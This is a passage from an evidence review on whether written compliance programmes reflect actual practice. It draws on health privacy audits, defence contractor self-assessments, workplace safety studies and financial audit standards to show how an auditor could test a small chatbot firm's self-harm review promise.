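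These were desk reviews, based on documents that each organisation had ten business days to upload. The auditors could not test whether a former employee's password still worked, or ask a receptionist what happens when a laptop goes missing. An organisation could therefore have scored well with documents that did not match its practice. The online notice was an exception, because auditors could open the link themselves. Some links led to error messages, and those organisations got a 4 or a 5.

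There is some reason to think the poor security ratings reflect more than bad filing. In an earlier pilot, the office had visited organisations in person and found the same weaknesses in risk analysis and risk management. (It chose those two duties for the later audits partly for that reason, so the low scores describe known trouble spots and not security compliance in general.)

The HHS Office of Inspector General later reviewed the programme in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) and found that the auditors had assessed only 8 of the 180 requirements in their protocol. Two of the eight concerned security administration, and none concerned physical or technical safeguards such as locks and access controls. The Office for Civil Rights identified serious problems at more than 70 organisations and opened three follow-up reviews, but it did not require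 anyone to fix what the auditors had found.

The Office for Civil Rights replied that it lacked the money and staff to pursue every deficiency, and that it had designed the audits as voluntary technical assistance. If organisations could decline, those with the worst files had the most reason to, so the results across all organisations would be worse than the table shows. As of mid-2024, the office had done no further audits since 2017. HHS has since announced that it will audit 50 organisations on the security rules most relevant to hacking and publish a report.

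### Defence contractors mark their own work

The health auditors at least read the files. Most American defence contractors have only had to send in a number.

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that the US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses. Since 2016 the department has required contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements from a NIST standard. A contractor that meets them all scores 110. Each missed requirement lowers the score, some by several points, so it can fall as low as minus 203.

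A contractor that scores below 110 must write a plan for closing the gaps, according to the rule that set up the certification scheme (Department of Defense, 2024). A low score is therefore an admission of gaps, and an honest contractor can have one. A score is misleading when a firm claims points for a control that does not operate.

According to a summary by the consultancy ITG, the department's assessment method gives these self-scores only "low" confidence because the contractors produce them. Confidence rises to "medium" if department staff read the firm's written security plan, although they are still checking only a description of the firm's security.

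By October 2024, government assessors had directly checked only 357 firms, including the department's major contractors, so the group was neither random nor typical of small suppliers. The department's inspector general had reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the required controls, and GAO says the department created the certification scheme in response. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) reached the same conclusion about ten universities and research contractors. These audits show that some contractors lacked required controls, but they do not measure how often contractors' scores were wrong, or by how much.

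Court settlements give a few examples. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, scored itself 104 out of 110 in 2021. The following year, a consultant it had hired put the score at minus 142. The company did not correct the figure in the government's database until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. A smaller settlement in June 2026, for $507,144, followed a routine government audit, according to Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* (2026). Prosecutors pursue the worst gaps they hear about, so these cases don't show how inaccurate self-scores usually are.

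### Scores rose while confidence in them fell

The best-known recent figures come from a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors. Merrill Research ran it, and CyberSheath, which sells cybersecurity compliance services to such firms, paid for it. The average self-score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026), while the share of scoring contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%.

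Firms may be knowingly inflating their scores, but the older figures are a reason for caution. In 2024 the average score was minus 12, and 94% of contractors were confident in their scores. That confidence could have been reasonable, because a firm can be quite sure that its security is poor. Perhaps the points added since then are the doubtful ones. But contractors in May also expected outside assessors to start arriving in November, and people who expect an inspection look harder at their own claims. The old confidence may therefore have been mistaken, and the 65% may be a sign of growing honesty. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because nobody checked the scores.

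The average also needs careful interpretation because most firms were not claiming to be compliant. Only 67% of respondents had submitted a score, and the average leaves out the rest. Among those who had, the average of 51 is far below the 88 points a contractor needs for conditional certification.

A less quoted result may be more useful because it compares what firms believed with what an assessor concluded, which neither the scores nor the confidence figures do. Among respondents that had already had an outside assessment, 63% said they passed at the first attempt. More than a third did not, although these firms had presumably thought they were ready and 97% of them had paid for outside help to prepare. This is weak evidence, since the firms reported their own results and had chosen to go early.

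Kiteworks, a security software company, published a second survey, of 273 contractors, days after the government suspended outside assessments. Of those contractors, 96% were confident that their score would hold up under review, but only 60% had a current score on file (MeriTalk, 2026). Among the contractors with the weakest compliance, 80% were still confident.

The apparent contradiction between the 96% and the 65% probably has more to do with the survey questions than with the contractors. The CyberSheath figure counts only people who were "extremely" or "very" confident, and the two companies surveyed different firms at different times. Both sponsors also profit when contractors worry about compliance. Kiteworks sells a government-authorised platform and counts the use of one as evidence of readiness. The direction of its finding is believable, but its measure of who is "ready" deserves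 less weight.

### The outside check that the Pentagon paused

The Defense Department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to move away from what it called a "self-attestation" model. The first phase, which began in November 2025, still used self-assessment. The second phase would have sent accredited private assessors to many firms starting on 10 November 2026.

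On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase, blaming prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors, according to Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026). GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. For now the department relies on self-assessments and evaluations by its own staff, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By the end of October a task force had listed possible reforms, including a narrower restart, but the department had not approved any or set a new date, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*.

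The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If the two figures are comparable, certification without an outside assessor would still cost roughly two-thirds as much. The department's own earlier estimates for the assessment alone ranged from about $4,000 to about $118,000, depending on the type.

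Most of the money seems to go on meeting the requirements and documenting them. Firms that answered the department's request for comments often complained about software licences, specialised systems and paperwork. Hive Systems relays the question of why certification would make contractors buy security now when they have had to meet these requirements for years. A firm that had already done the work would mainly face the assessor's fee, so the complaints are indirect evidence that many had not. They do not prove that those firms lied, since some will have reported low scores all along.

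The episode is discouraging for oversight of AI deployers. A customer with enormous buying power spent seven years trying to replace self-scores with outside checks, then stopped four months before the main phase because small firms could not afford them.

### Template policies at law firms and investment advisers

Regulators of small professional firms have looked more closely at the documents. In 2019 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees law firms in England and Wales, asked 400 firms for the written money-laundering risk assessment that the rules require. It judged that 83 (21%) did not comply. Some firms had used a template without adapting it to their own clients and services.

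A rate of 21% looks much better than the health results, but the solicitors' regulator was asking an easier question. It wanted to know whether a firm had an adequate document. A firm could write a thoughtful assessment, file it and never look at it again, and it would have passed. The figure counts bad paperwork, which may or may not go with bad practice. (How much template text reveals about the firm behind it is a separate problem.)

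Examiners at the US Securities and Exchange Commission inspect investment advisers' work as well as their manuals, so they can check whether advisers follow their own policies. In a November 2020 notice on adviser compliance programmes, they described off-the-shelf policies containing information unrelated to the adviser. They also described policies that were paper-only in the strict sense, because advisers did not do what the policies required, such as training employees, reviewing advertisements or testing business continuity plans. Some compliance officers had so many other duties that they did not appear to spend enough time on compliance.

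The notice includes no numbers. The commission tends to examine advisers that look risky, so a count would have overstated the problem across the industry.

### Direct evidence on AI

Two surveys come closer to the subject, though neither compares a written AI policy with what a firm does.

The Responsible AI Index, produced by the research firm Fifth Quadrant with backing from Australia's National AI Centre, compares what executives believe about their organisation's use of AI with the practices they report having in place. In the 2024 edition, 78% believed their organisation was using AI safely and responsibly, but the index rated that belief correct in only 29% of cases. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of the 38 practices listed.

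That is a large gap, but the same executives reported both figures. Nobody visited to check whether the 12 practices existed, so the real number may be lower. A very small firm might also use AI responsibly without many of the 38 practices, since it has little need for a formal oversight structure when all its staff work in one room. The index measures overconfidence, which is different from a mismatch between written policy and practice. An overconfident executive may have no written policy, or may have one that sincerely repeats the mistaken belief.

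The other survey concerns hospitals, which count as deployers when they use software to predict, for example, which patients will deteriorate. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic records system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

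Local testing matters because a model that works well on one population can do badly on another, and the supplier cannot know in advance how well it will work at each hospital. Testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. Most small deployers are like the hospitals that tested less, which tended to be poorer, independent and reliant on a bought model, and even a struggling hospital has far more staff than the chatbot firm.

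The researchers did not ask whether each hospital had a policy that required testing, so these figures can show that testing was not done, but not that a hospital broke its own policy. The hospitals also reported on themselves. If the defence scores are any guide, 61% is more likely to be too high than too low.

The results below measure different things, so averaging their percentages would be a mistake.

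| Study | Sample | Method | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2016–17 | 166 health organisations and 41 contractors, chosen at random | Desk review | 75 of 103 did well on posting a notice, 9 of 63 on risk analysis, 4 of 63 on risk management | How many could document compliance, but not whether controls operated |
| DoD Office of Inspector General, 2022 | 10 academic and research contractors | Government audit | Required controls not consistently in place | That real gaps existed, but not how common they were |
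| CyberSheath survey, 2026 | 302 defence contractors | Vendor-funded survey | Average score up from 33 to 51; confidence down from 89% to 65% | What firms claimed and how far they trusted it |
| Kiteworks survey, 2026 | 273 defence contractors | Vendor's own survey | 96% confident in their score; 60% had a current one on file | Overconfidence, by the vendor's measure |
| Solicitors Regulation Authority, 2019 | 400 law firms | Review of one required document | 21% did not comply | How often the document was inadequate |
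| Securities and Exchange Commission, 2020 | Investment advisers that examiners had inspected | Examination of manuals and work | Unadapted templates; required actions not carried out; no rates | That paper-only policies occurred, and in what forms |
| Responsible AI Index, 2024 | Australian executives | Survey | 78% believed their AI use was responsible; the belief was correct in 29% of cases | Belief against self-reported practice |
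| Nong and colleagues, 2023 data | US hospitals | Survey | 61% of those with models tested accuracy locally; 44% tested for bias | How self-reported testing varied with resources |

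## When does a written programme change what a firm does?

Lawmakers who require a written safety programme hope that writing it will get firms to carry it out. California has required one from every employer since July 1991. Some twenty years later, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, checked whether the rule had prevented injuries. Injury rates fell after inspectors caught employers failing to train workers or deal with hazards, but not after they caught employers without the document.

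Parts of that result are less certain than they look. Evaluations of voluntary safety schemes in Pennsylvania and Ontario, and two studies of American industrial sites that promised to police their own pollution, mostly found similar results. This research provides little evidence about very small firms.

### What California's inspectors looked for

The California rule covers most of what a safety professional would want. An employer must put someone in charge, look for hazards and correct them, investigate injuries, train workers, and write the programme down. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011), a draft of the RAND study, reports that inspectors from Cal-OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, had to check the programme in almost every inspection. But the agency's leaders told the researchers that many inspectors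 asked only whether the employer had the document.

Inspectors had reasons to stop there. Agency policy was to cite the other duties only if at least one breach was serious. The agency also used the number of inspections as a measure of productivity, so an inspector who investigated further could end up with no extra citations and fewer inspections. Employers could buy a ready-made programme from a vendor and file it with hardly any thought.

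Inspectors found some breach of the rule in about a quarter of inspections, according to RAND's announcement in Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012). In about 20% of inspections they cited only the missing document, for which the average penalty was $150. In about 5% they cited a failure to do the work itself. The two groups of workplaces differed in other ways too:

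| | Cited for the missing document | Cited for failures such as not training workers or investigating injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inspections | About 20% | About 5% |
| Citations at workplaces with fewer than 20 employees | 55% | 26% |
| Earlier safety record | Better than other inspected workplaces | Worse than other inspected workplaces |
| Injury rate afterwards | No detectable change | Down more than 20% over two years |

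The 5% figure surely understates how many employers neglected the work, because an inspector who only asks for a document won't discover that nobody has trained the staff. John Mendeloff, the lead researcher, told Insurance Journal (2012) that it would go too far to call the whole scheme a paper programme, "but I'm saying that there is some of that".

### Could bad luck explain the fall?

The 20% figure comes from a RAND study that compared injury rates in the year before each inspection with those in the two years after it, using logs that a federal agency collects from employers. RAND left out the year of the inspection because an accident had often prompted the visit and would have inflated that year's rate. It then tested whether rates fell further at workplaces with a given citation than at other inspected workplaces, after adjusting for industry, year and whether inspectors had imposed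 a penalty. The study covered inspections up to 2006 in manufacturing, transportation, utilities, wholesale trade and health care, but not in construction or farming.

Injuries at a single workplace are partly a matter of luck, so an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one even if nobody changes anything. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The Institute for Work & Health's *Regression to the mean* explains the usual remedy, which is to assign firms at random to a programme or a control group. The change in the control group then shows how much would have happened anyway. Inspectors don't issue citations at random, so RAND had to use other inspected workplaces as its control group, which works well only if the groups started with similar records.

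They did not. In two of RAND's three data sets, workplaces that inspectors cited for failing to train workers or investigate accidents had worse earlier records than the rest, and workplaces without the document had better ones. Regression to the mean would therefore tend to produce the pattern that RAND found, with a fall in the first group and no fall, or even a rise, in the second. (The estimate for the second group was in fact a rise of about 16%, though chance could easily account for it.)

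Luck probably isn't the whole explanation. One of the data sets that showed the poor records covered three years of insurance losses, long enough for some of the luck to even out, and a workplace that is dangerous year after year doesn't return to normal on its own. But the RAND draft does not rule luck out, and the result has other weaknesses.

The main estimate comes from 475 workplaces where no accident had prompted the inspection. If citations made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Among 441 workplaces inspected because of an accident, the estimated fall was about half as large and could easily be due to chance. A separate data set, built from workers' compensation reports, showed no effect, but it was missing about a quarter of the reports that insurers should have filed, so it is only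 weak evidence against the result.

It is also hard to tell which part of the inspection reduced injuries. Training citations were associated with the largest falls in injuries, but they also carried the highest penalties. Inspectors who cited a failure to train had also looked harder than usual and, on average, found many more breaches of all kinds. Injuries may therefore have fallen because the firm put guards on its machines, rather than because it trained its workers.

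There is little statewide evidence that the requirement worked by itself. RAND found no sign that California's workplace death rate fell relative to other states' after 1991. Inspectors found breaches on first inspections as often in 2007 as in 1993, so employers who had not yet been inspected were apparently still unaware of the rule or unpersuaded by it. Employers usually complied after a first citation, but for most of them that meant producing a document.

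Wider research on inspections makes the encouraging half of the RAND result more believable. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces than at uninspected ones, with a wide plausible range of 3% to 43%. Breaches of safety rules were about a third less common, although the plausible range for that estimate just included no difference. The studies covered many kinds of inspection and did not separate inspectors who read documents from those who watched the work.

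RAND mainly advised inspectors to start from the hazard and work back to the programme. For example, an inspector who finds an unguarded machine should ask the manager why the prevention programme did not catch it. According to Mendeloff and colleagues, Britain's safety inspectors already do much the same with the risk assessments that employers there must write. At the chatbot firm, an inspector could start with a conversation in which the filter missed a suicidal user, then ask how the review process let it through.

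### Joining a scheme and doing what it asks

California forced employers to have a programme. A voluntary scheme might do better, since the firms that join should be the more willing ones.

Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given firms 5% off their workers' compensation premiums if they set up a safety committee of managers and workers that meets certain criteria. In *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008) matched participants with non-participants that had a similar estimated chance of joining, and found that injury rates fell no further among the participants. But in a sample of participants whose compliance state officials had audited, injury rates fell more at firms that complied well than at firms that complied poorly. According to Mendeloff and colleagues, training the committee's members was the best predictor of improvement among about 500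 firms.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the programme probably prevents injuries, but that too few firms complied for the effect to show in the average. However, a firm that runs its safety committee properly probably runs other things properly too, and might have improved without any committee. The figures fit this explanation equally well. The distinction matters less to an inspector than to a policymaker, because in either case the audit, unlike the certificate, identified the firms that were getting safer.

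The Health and Safety Excellence program, which Ontario's workers' compensation board launched in November 2019, requires more of firms. A firm registers with an approved provider and picks safety topics for an action plan, which it has up to 12 months to complete and validate. It earns a premium rebate as it progresses. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) compared 1,680 participating firms with 1,680 similar firms that never enrolled, and followed them for up to four years.

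Enrolment made no clear difference to the rate of lost-time injuries, which keep a worker away beyond the day of the incident. However, that rate included COVID-19 infections at work, which the scheme was not designed to prevent. Without the COVID-19 claims, the rate fell by 9% in the first group of firms to enrol and by 11% in the second, relative to matched firms.

Firms that completed at least one action plan also had 9% fewer of these non-COVID injuries than their own matched firms, and 14% fewer in the fourth year. The 9% is no better than the figures for everyone who enrolled, and the first group to enrol had a 15% reduction in its own fourth year. So the results give little support to Sivaraj and colleagues' view that completing a plan provides a stronger sign that the programme works than the enrolment results, which they call weak and inconsistent. Completing a plan, like enrolling,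 had no visible effect when COVID-19 claims were included. The Ontario results are therefore much weaker evidence than Pennsylvania's that carrying out a programme matters more than signing up for it.

Sivaraj and colleagues also point out that firms in the scheme may have learned to handle claims better. If an employer gives an injured worker light duties the next morning, the injury doesn't count as lost time, although the worker is just as hurt. A safety scheme can therefore improve a firm's figures more than its safety, and anyone who judges AI deployers by the number of incidents they report should expect the same problem.

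Certified standards add an outside audit, and on average their results look better. OHSAS 18001 was a widely used safety management standard and a forerunner of ISO 45001. In the evaluations that Sivaraj and colleagues summarise, certification was associated with injury reductions of 1.5% in Spain, 15% in Denmark and 20–24% in the United States, although the studies counted different kinds of injury. Canada's Certificate of Recognition, which also requires an audit, was associated with reductions of 12–28%. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that certificates are only for show.

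However, certification is voluntary, and safer or better-run firms may be more likely to seek it. An average for all certified firms also combines those that use the standard every day with those that follow it only when an audit is due. The AI start-up with an ISO 42001 certificate, whose developers saw record-keeping as box-ticking, could have been anywhere between the two.

### Which promises of self-policing held

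In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked which of those that had committed to regulate themselves went on to comply better with the law.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to do so.

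Heavy surveillance helped but explicit threats hurt, although both put pressure on a firm. Short and Toffel explain the difference by motive. A firm that commits freely may do so partly because it thinks compliance is right, and an explicit threat can undermine that motive. A firm under threat may also commit simply to make the threat go away, which the announcement alone may achieve. But regulators presumably threaten firms they already distrust, so some of the difference may come from which firms they threatened. Short and Toffel still conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional deterrence.

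Toffel and Short's earlier study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), examined the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that agree to monitor themselves systematically and report their own violations. On average, facilities that made this commitment later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of either among facilities with worse records.

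So regulators could learn something useful from the commitment, but only about facilities they already had reason to trust. The two studies are also in some tension, because if close surveillance is what makes firms keep their promises, rewarding a promise with fewer inspections could make firms less likely to keep it. The 2008 results suggest that regulators can take this risk with firms that have clean records. They provide little evidence about firms with no record, and most small AI deployers have never been inspected.

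Toffel and Short also explain why some promises are more informative than others. In economics, a *signal* is an action that shows outsiders a quality they can't observe directly. It is reliable only if faking it is too difficult or risky to be worthwhile. A code of conduct takes almost no effort to publish, so good and bad firms can both have one. Reporting its own violations is riskier for a firm, because it draws a regulator's attention to them. Toffel and Short complain that agencies eager for participants often make voluntary programmes so easy to join that joining no longer works as a signal. They cite a review of voluntary environmental programmes in which participants did no better than firms that stayed out.

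By this reasoning, the chatbot firm's sentence about reviewing every conversation within an hour is a weak signal. A monthly list of the conversations it reviewed late would be a stronger one, although a dishonest firm could still leave some out.

### Conditions, conflicts and the smallest firms

The most consistent finding across the studies is that having a document or joining a scheme did not reliably separate firms that got safer from firms that did not. In California and Pennsylvania, the useful information came from someone checking whether the firm was doing the work. In the pollution studies, it came from close surveillance and the firm's past behaviour. These results are consistent with decoupling, but also with some firms simply being better run than others. None of the studies assigned firms at random, so they cannot settle which explanation is right.

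The studies differ on whether firms with poor records improve. The Californian workplaces with the largest falls in injuries had worse than average records, whereas promises of self-policing led to little improvement among polluters with poor records. The difference may be that the Californian employers had to fix a failure that an inspector had identified, while the polluters had made only a general commitment. If so, a regulator who catches a paper-only deployer should order it to build the missing control rather than accept a new policy.

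The evidence on punishment also conflicts. Mendeloff and colleagues review earlier studies of federal safety inspections, which mostly found that injuries fell only when inspectors imposed penalties. Short and Toffel found that firms were less likely to keep promises made under an explicit threat. Perhaps managers learn what to fix when they are fined for a specific failure, but mainly make promises when a promise is enough to remove a threat. No study here tested this explanation directly.

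The largest gap in this research is evidence on very small firms. The Ontario evaluation found no clear effect among firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which made up just over half of the matched firms. Only about 17% of the matched firms had fewer than 20, and the evaluation gave no separate results for those. Sivaraj and colleagues also summarise evaluations of a Canadian certificate designed for small employers, which found little evidence that it reduced injuries. A small firm may get less from a formal programme because it has nobody to run it, or because the owner was already doing the useful parts informally. An effect is also harder to detect in a firm that has an injury only once every few years.

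RAND's injury logs came mostly from workplaces with at least 40 employees, and the researchers excluded any with fewer than 11. Yet about a quarter of Cal-OSHA's inspections in the same industries were at workplaces with ten or fewer employees. Small workplaces were the most likely to lack a written programme. It is unclear what this meant, because workplaces without one reported fewer injuries than others, but inspectors found about twice as many violations there. Mendeloff and colleagues suspect that small employers fail to report many injuries, though they acknowledge that a small workplace can be safe without a written programme.

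## How do auditors test whether a control works?

Auditors check whether a control would work if people carried it out as written, and then whether people did carry it out. The most detailed rules for these checks come from financial auditing, where the usual concern is a false entry in the accounts. The rules used below are from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The PCAOB did not write them for small chatbot firms, but most of them carry over, because reviewing a flagged conversation is fairly similar to reviewing a suspicious payment.

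Customers and regulators rarely see this testing directly. They are more likely to see a SOC 2 security report or a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Either can be genuine and still contain no information about the self-harm review.

### The design test and the operating test

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, auditors testing a control's design assume that the people operating it have the necessary authority and competence. When auditors test its operation, they check whether those people have both.

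The chatbot firm's objective is to get help quickly to a user in danger. For the design test, an auditor would check whether the filter detects the ways people write about suicide, whether the rota covers nights and weekends, and whether the reviewer can take over a chat. For the operating test, the auditor would choose a period, such as the last six months, and check whether a trained person reviewed each flagged conversation within the hour.

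The operating test also covers whether the person performing the control is competent. If the trained colleague leaves and an untrained sales assistant starts opening the alerts, the firm can fail the test even if it meets its one-hour target every time.

The PCAOB allows a control to pass with some deviations, because no control gives absolute assurance, but it asks for more evidence where a failure would do more damage. Missing a message from a suicidal customer, for example, might do much more harm than missing a check on a small invoice. An auditor of the chatbot firm should therefore decide how many missed reviews are tolerable before looking at the log, so that the results don't influence the limit.

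### Four kinds of evidence

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The table runs from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | At the chatbot firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the reviewer what happens when an alert arrives | People may describe the process they believe in |
| Observation | Watch the reviewer handle an alert | It covers one moment, and people may act differently when watched |
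| Inspection of records | Read the log of flags, review times and decisions | The firm produced the log |
| Reperformance | Read the same conversations and decide independently what each one needed | It is slow and takes training |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.

Observation is difficult at a small firm because the control may rarely be used. If the filter flags 40 conversations in six months, an alert arrives about every four and a half days, so an auditor could spend a whole day beside the reviewer without seeing one.

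The PCAOB's *AS 1105* treats evidence as more reliable if the auditor obtains it directly, if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, or if it is an original and not a copy. A log that the auditor opens on the firm's system is therefore better evidence than a screenshot from the manager. Collecting more screenshots adds little, since more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality. Auditors must follow up signs that a document may be false, but the PCAOB does not expect them to be experts in authentication, so they could miss a careful forgery.

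Auditors need to take particular care with reviews, because the record of one is often just a tick. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body that represents audit firms, warned that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. The auditor has to look at what the reviewer examined, what they did about it and what they concluded. If the chatbot firm's log contains only the word "reviewed" and a time, the auditor can't tell from it whether anyone did more than click a button.

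Reperformance deals with this, but auditors still need the log. An auditor can judge whether the reviewer's decision was sensible by rereading the conversation, but can't tell from it whether the reviewer decided within an hour.

### Auditing the self-harm promise

Suppose the chatbot firm's filter has flagged 40 conversations in the past six months. The auditor first follows one of them from start to finish, which auditors call a *walkthrough*. The auditor should pick the conversation, because the firm would naturally offer one that went well.

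In a walkthrough, the auditor questions staff at each important step, using the same documents and systems they use. Here, the auditor would look for the customer's message, the filter's mark, the alert, the time somebody opened it, the decision, and whatever happened next. Asking "What would you do if the customer stopped replying?" can help show whether the reviewer knows the procedure. At the firm whose alerts go to an unopened mailbox, the trail of a recent conversation would stop at the mailbox. The auditor should not rely on an old conversation, because the control worked until the trained colleague left.

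The auditor then needs the full list of flags and should get it from the system, not the manager. If the manager leaves out the missed conversations, by accident or on purpose, later checks will find no problem. The PCAOB requires auditors to test whether information produced by a company is accurate and complete, or to test the controls that keep it so. The auditor could run the search personally and, if the model provider supplies the filter and keeps a count, compare the total with the provider's records. Those records are better evidence because they come from outside the firm, but if they arrive through the firm, the auditor still has to check that nobody there has changed them.

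Once the auditor has the full list, they compare the time of each flag with the time a reviewer opened the conversation. This shows which reviews were on time, which were late and which never happened. It can also expose reviews that were too fast to be real, such as 15 long conversations reviewed in two minutes. The auditor should read at least some of the conversations and make a decision about each before looking at the reviewer's.

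So far the audit has covered only the messages that the filter caught. To test the filter, the auditor sends the chatbot a message that it should flag, preferably late on a Sunday and in words that a simple phrase list would miss. One manager who isn't on the rota should know about the test, in case a real emergency arrives at the same moment. If nobody responds, the auditor has learned a lot, because it takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than that it is. If somebody does respond, the whole chain worked once, for one form of words. (Anyone with an ordinary account can send such a message too, but only an auditor with access can see where the alert went.)

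A larger set of test messages would show more about the filter, but messages the auditor makes up may not resemble what real customers write. Reading unflagged conversations at random is a poor alternative if missed cases are rare. If the filter missed a person in danger in one of every 1,000 unflagged conversations, a random sample of 59 would have only about a 6% chance of including such a case. Searching the unflagged conversations with a broader filter and reading the matches would be more efficient.

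Finally, the auditor should ask what happened when the reviewer was on holiday. The manager's answer is only inquiry, so the auditor should check it by taking the dates from the leave calendar and looking up the flags from those weeks. If nobody reviewed them, the control depended on one person. Reviews under the absent person's name also need an explanation. The reviewer may have worked while on leave, a colleague may have used the login, or somebody may have filled in the log afterwards. The PCAOB lists changes in the key people who perform a control among the factors that affect the control's risk, and in a firm with one trained reviewer, every absence is such a change.

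### How many reviews should the auditor check?

Checking ten of the 40 reviews sounds thorough, since it is a quarter of them. Suppose, however, that the firm missed four. The auditor's sample will look clean only if all four are among the 30 reviews that the auditor did not pick. The chance of this for the first missed review is 30 in 40. That leaves 29 unpicked places among the remaining 39 for the second, and so on:

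30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

Suppose a firm flagged 40 customers and ignored four of them. An auditor who checked a random sample of 10 flagged customers would find nothing wrong about 30% of the time. Even a sample of 20 would miss all four ignored customers about 5% of the time.

Checking all 40 is better, and at ten minutes each it takes less than seven hours. Testing every item is an accepted method. The PCAOB suggests it might suit a small number of large-value items, a significant risk that other methods can't address, or a test that the auditor can automate effectively. Comparing two timestamps is easy to automate, so even at a firm with thousands of flags, an auditor could check every response time and would need to sample only the conversations, which take longer to read.

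For that reading, the arithmetic is simpler, because removing one conversation from a very large pile hardly changes what is left. If a share *p* of the reviews are bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen reviews are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample so large that a clean result would be unlikely, with a chance of no more than 5%, if the failure rate were really 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

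The auditor therefore needs 59 clean reviews to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Replacing 0.95 with 0.90 in the same calculation gives 28.4, so 29 clean reviews are enough for a threshold of 10%. A threshold of 1% requires 299. These sample sizes allow for no bad reviews. An auditor who wants to allow for one must plan for a sample of 93 to reach the 5% threshold.

"95% confidence" means that a firm with a failure rate of 5% or more would produce a clean sample no more than one time in 20. A firm with a clean sample may still have many failures. If it has 2,000 flags a year, a 5% failure rate would affect 100 people.

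Random samples can also miss failures that all happened together. Suppose a firm reviews every flag except those that arrive during its reviewer's two-week holiday. If flags arrive evenly through the year, about 4% of them go unread, and a random sample of 59 flags would include none of the unread ones about 10% of the time. An auditor who checks the flags from those two weeks will find the failures. The PCAOB allows auditors to pick suspicious or risky items, but not to project the results onto the rest, because failures are likely to be more common among the items picked. The chatbot firm's auditor should use a random sample to estimate the failure rate and a targeted one to find the causes of the failures.

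### What auditors accept from small firms

At a large company, one person might review the conversations, another might check the reviews, and a third might control access to the log. A firm of 12 can't divide the work this way. The PCAOB recognises that smaller companies may use alternative controls and tells auditors to evaluate whether these are effective. For example, the chatbot firm could have its software email a monthly list of late and missed reviews to an outside adviser whom the founder cannot overrule.

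A small firm can also get help from outside. Auditors assessing a company's financial staff may consider the combined competence of the staff and any third parties that assist them. By the same reasoning, the chatbot firm could use a shared on-call service with trained reviewers and still pass. The auditor would then have to check whether the service responds to alerts, because payment records wouldn't show that.

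If a small company's written records are less formal, an auditor might still get enough evidence by combining inquiry with observation, inspection of informal documents or reperformance, according to the PCAOB. For example, if a founder reads every alert on a phone, the auditor could compare those alerts with the system's list of flags, check the call history for the customers the founder says looked serious, and send a test message that evening.

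Auditors can only partly check an informal control. If the founder read an alert in March, decided that it was a false alarm and deleted it, no auditor can reconstruct that decision in September. Observation and test messages are evidence about the present, but the promise covered every conversation, including past ones. The PCAOB allows informal evidence but doesn't lower the standard of proof, and it says only that such evidence *might* be sufficient.

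A small firm may carry out a control without recording it, but this is less of a problem for software than for most small businesses. A shopkeeper can check the fire exit each morning and leave no trace, whereas a chatbot, an email account and a phone all record times automatically. These records are good evidence of how quickly the founder responded to an alert, but not of whether the founder judged it well. To test that, the auditor could ask the founder to write one line about each alert for the next three months, then come back to read the notes. This would take the founder a few minutes a week, and it would probably show whether the firm had a control it never logged or had no control at all.

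At the smallest firms, the founder can override any control, because the same person does the review, runs the log, signs the policy and pays the auditor. The PCAOB warns that controls against management override may be particularly important at smaller companies, where senior managers do more of the work themselves. It suggests closer oversight by the audit committee, but a firm of 12 people is unlikely to have one.

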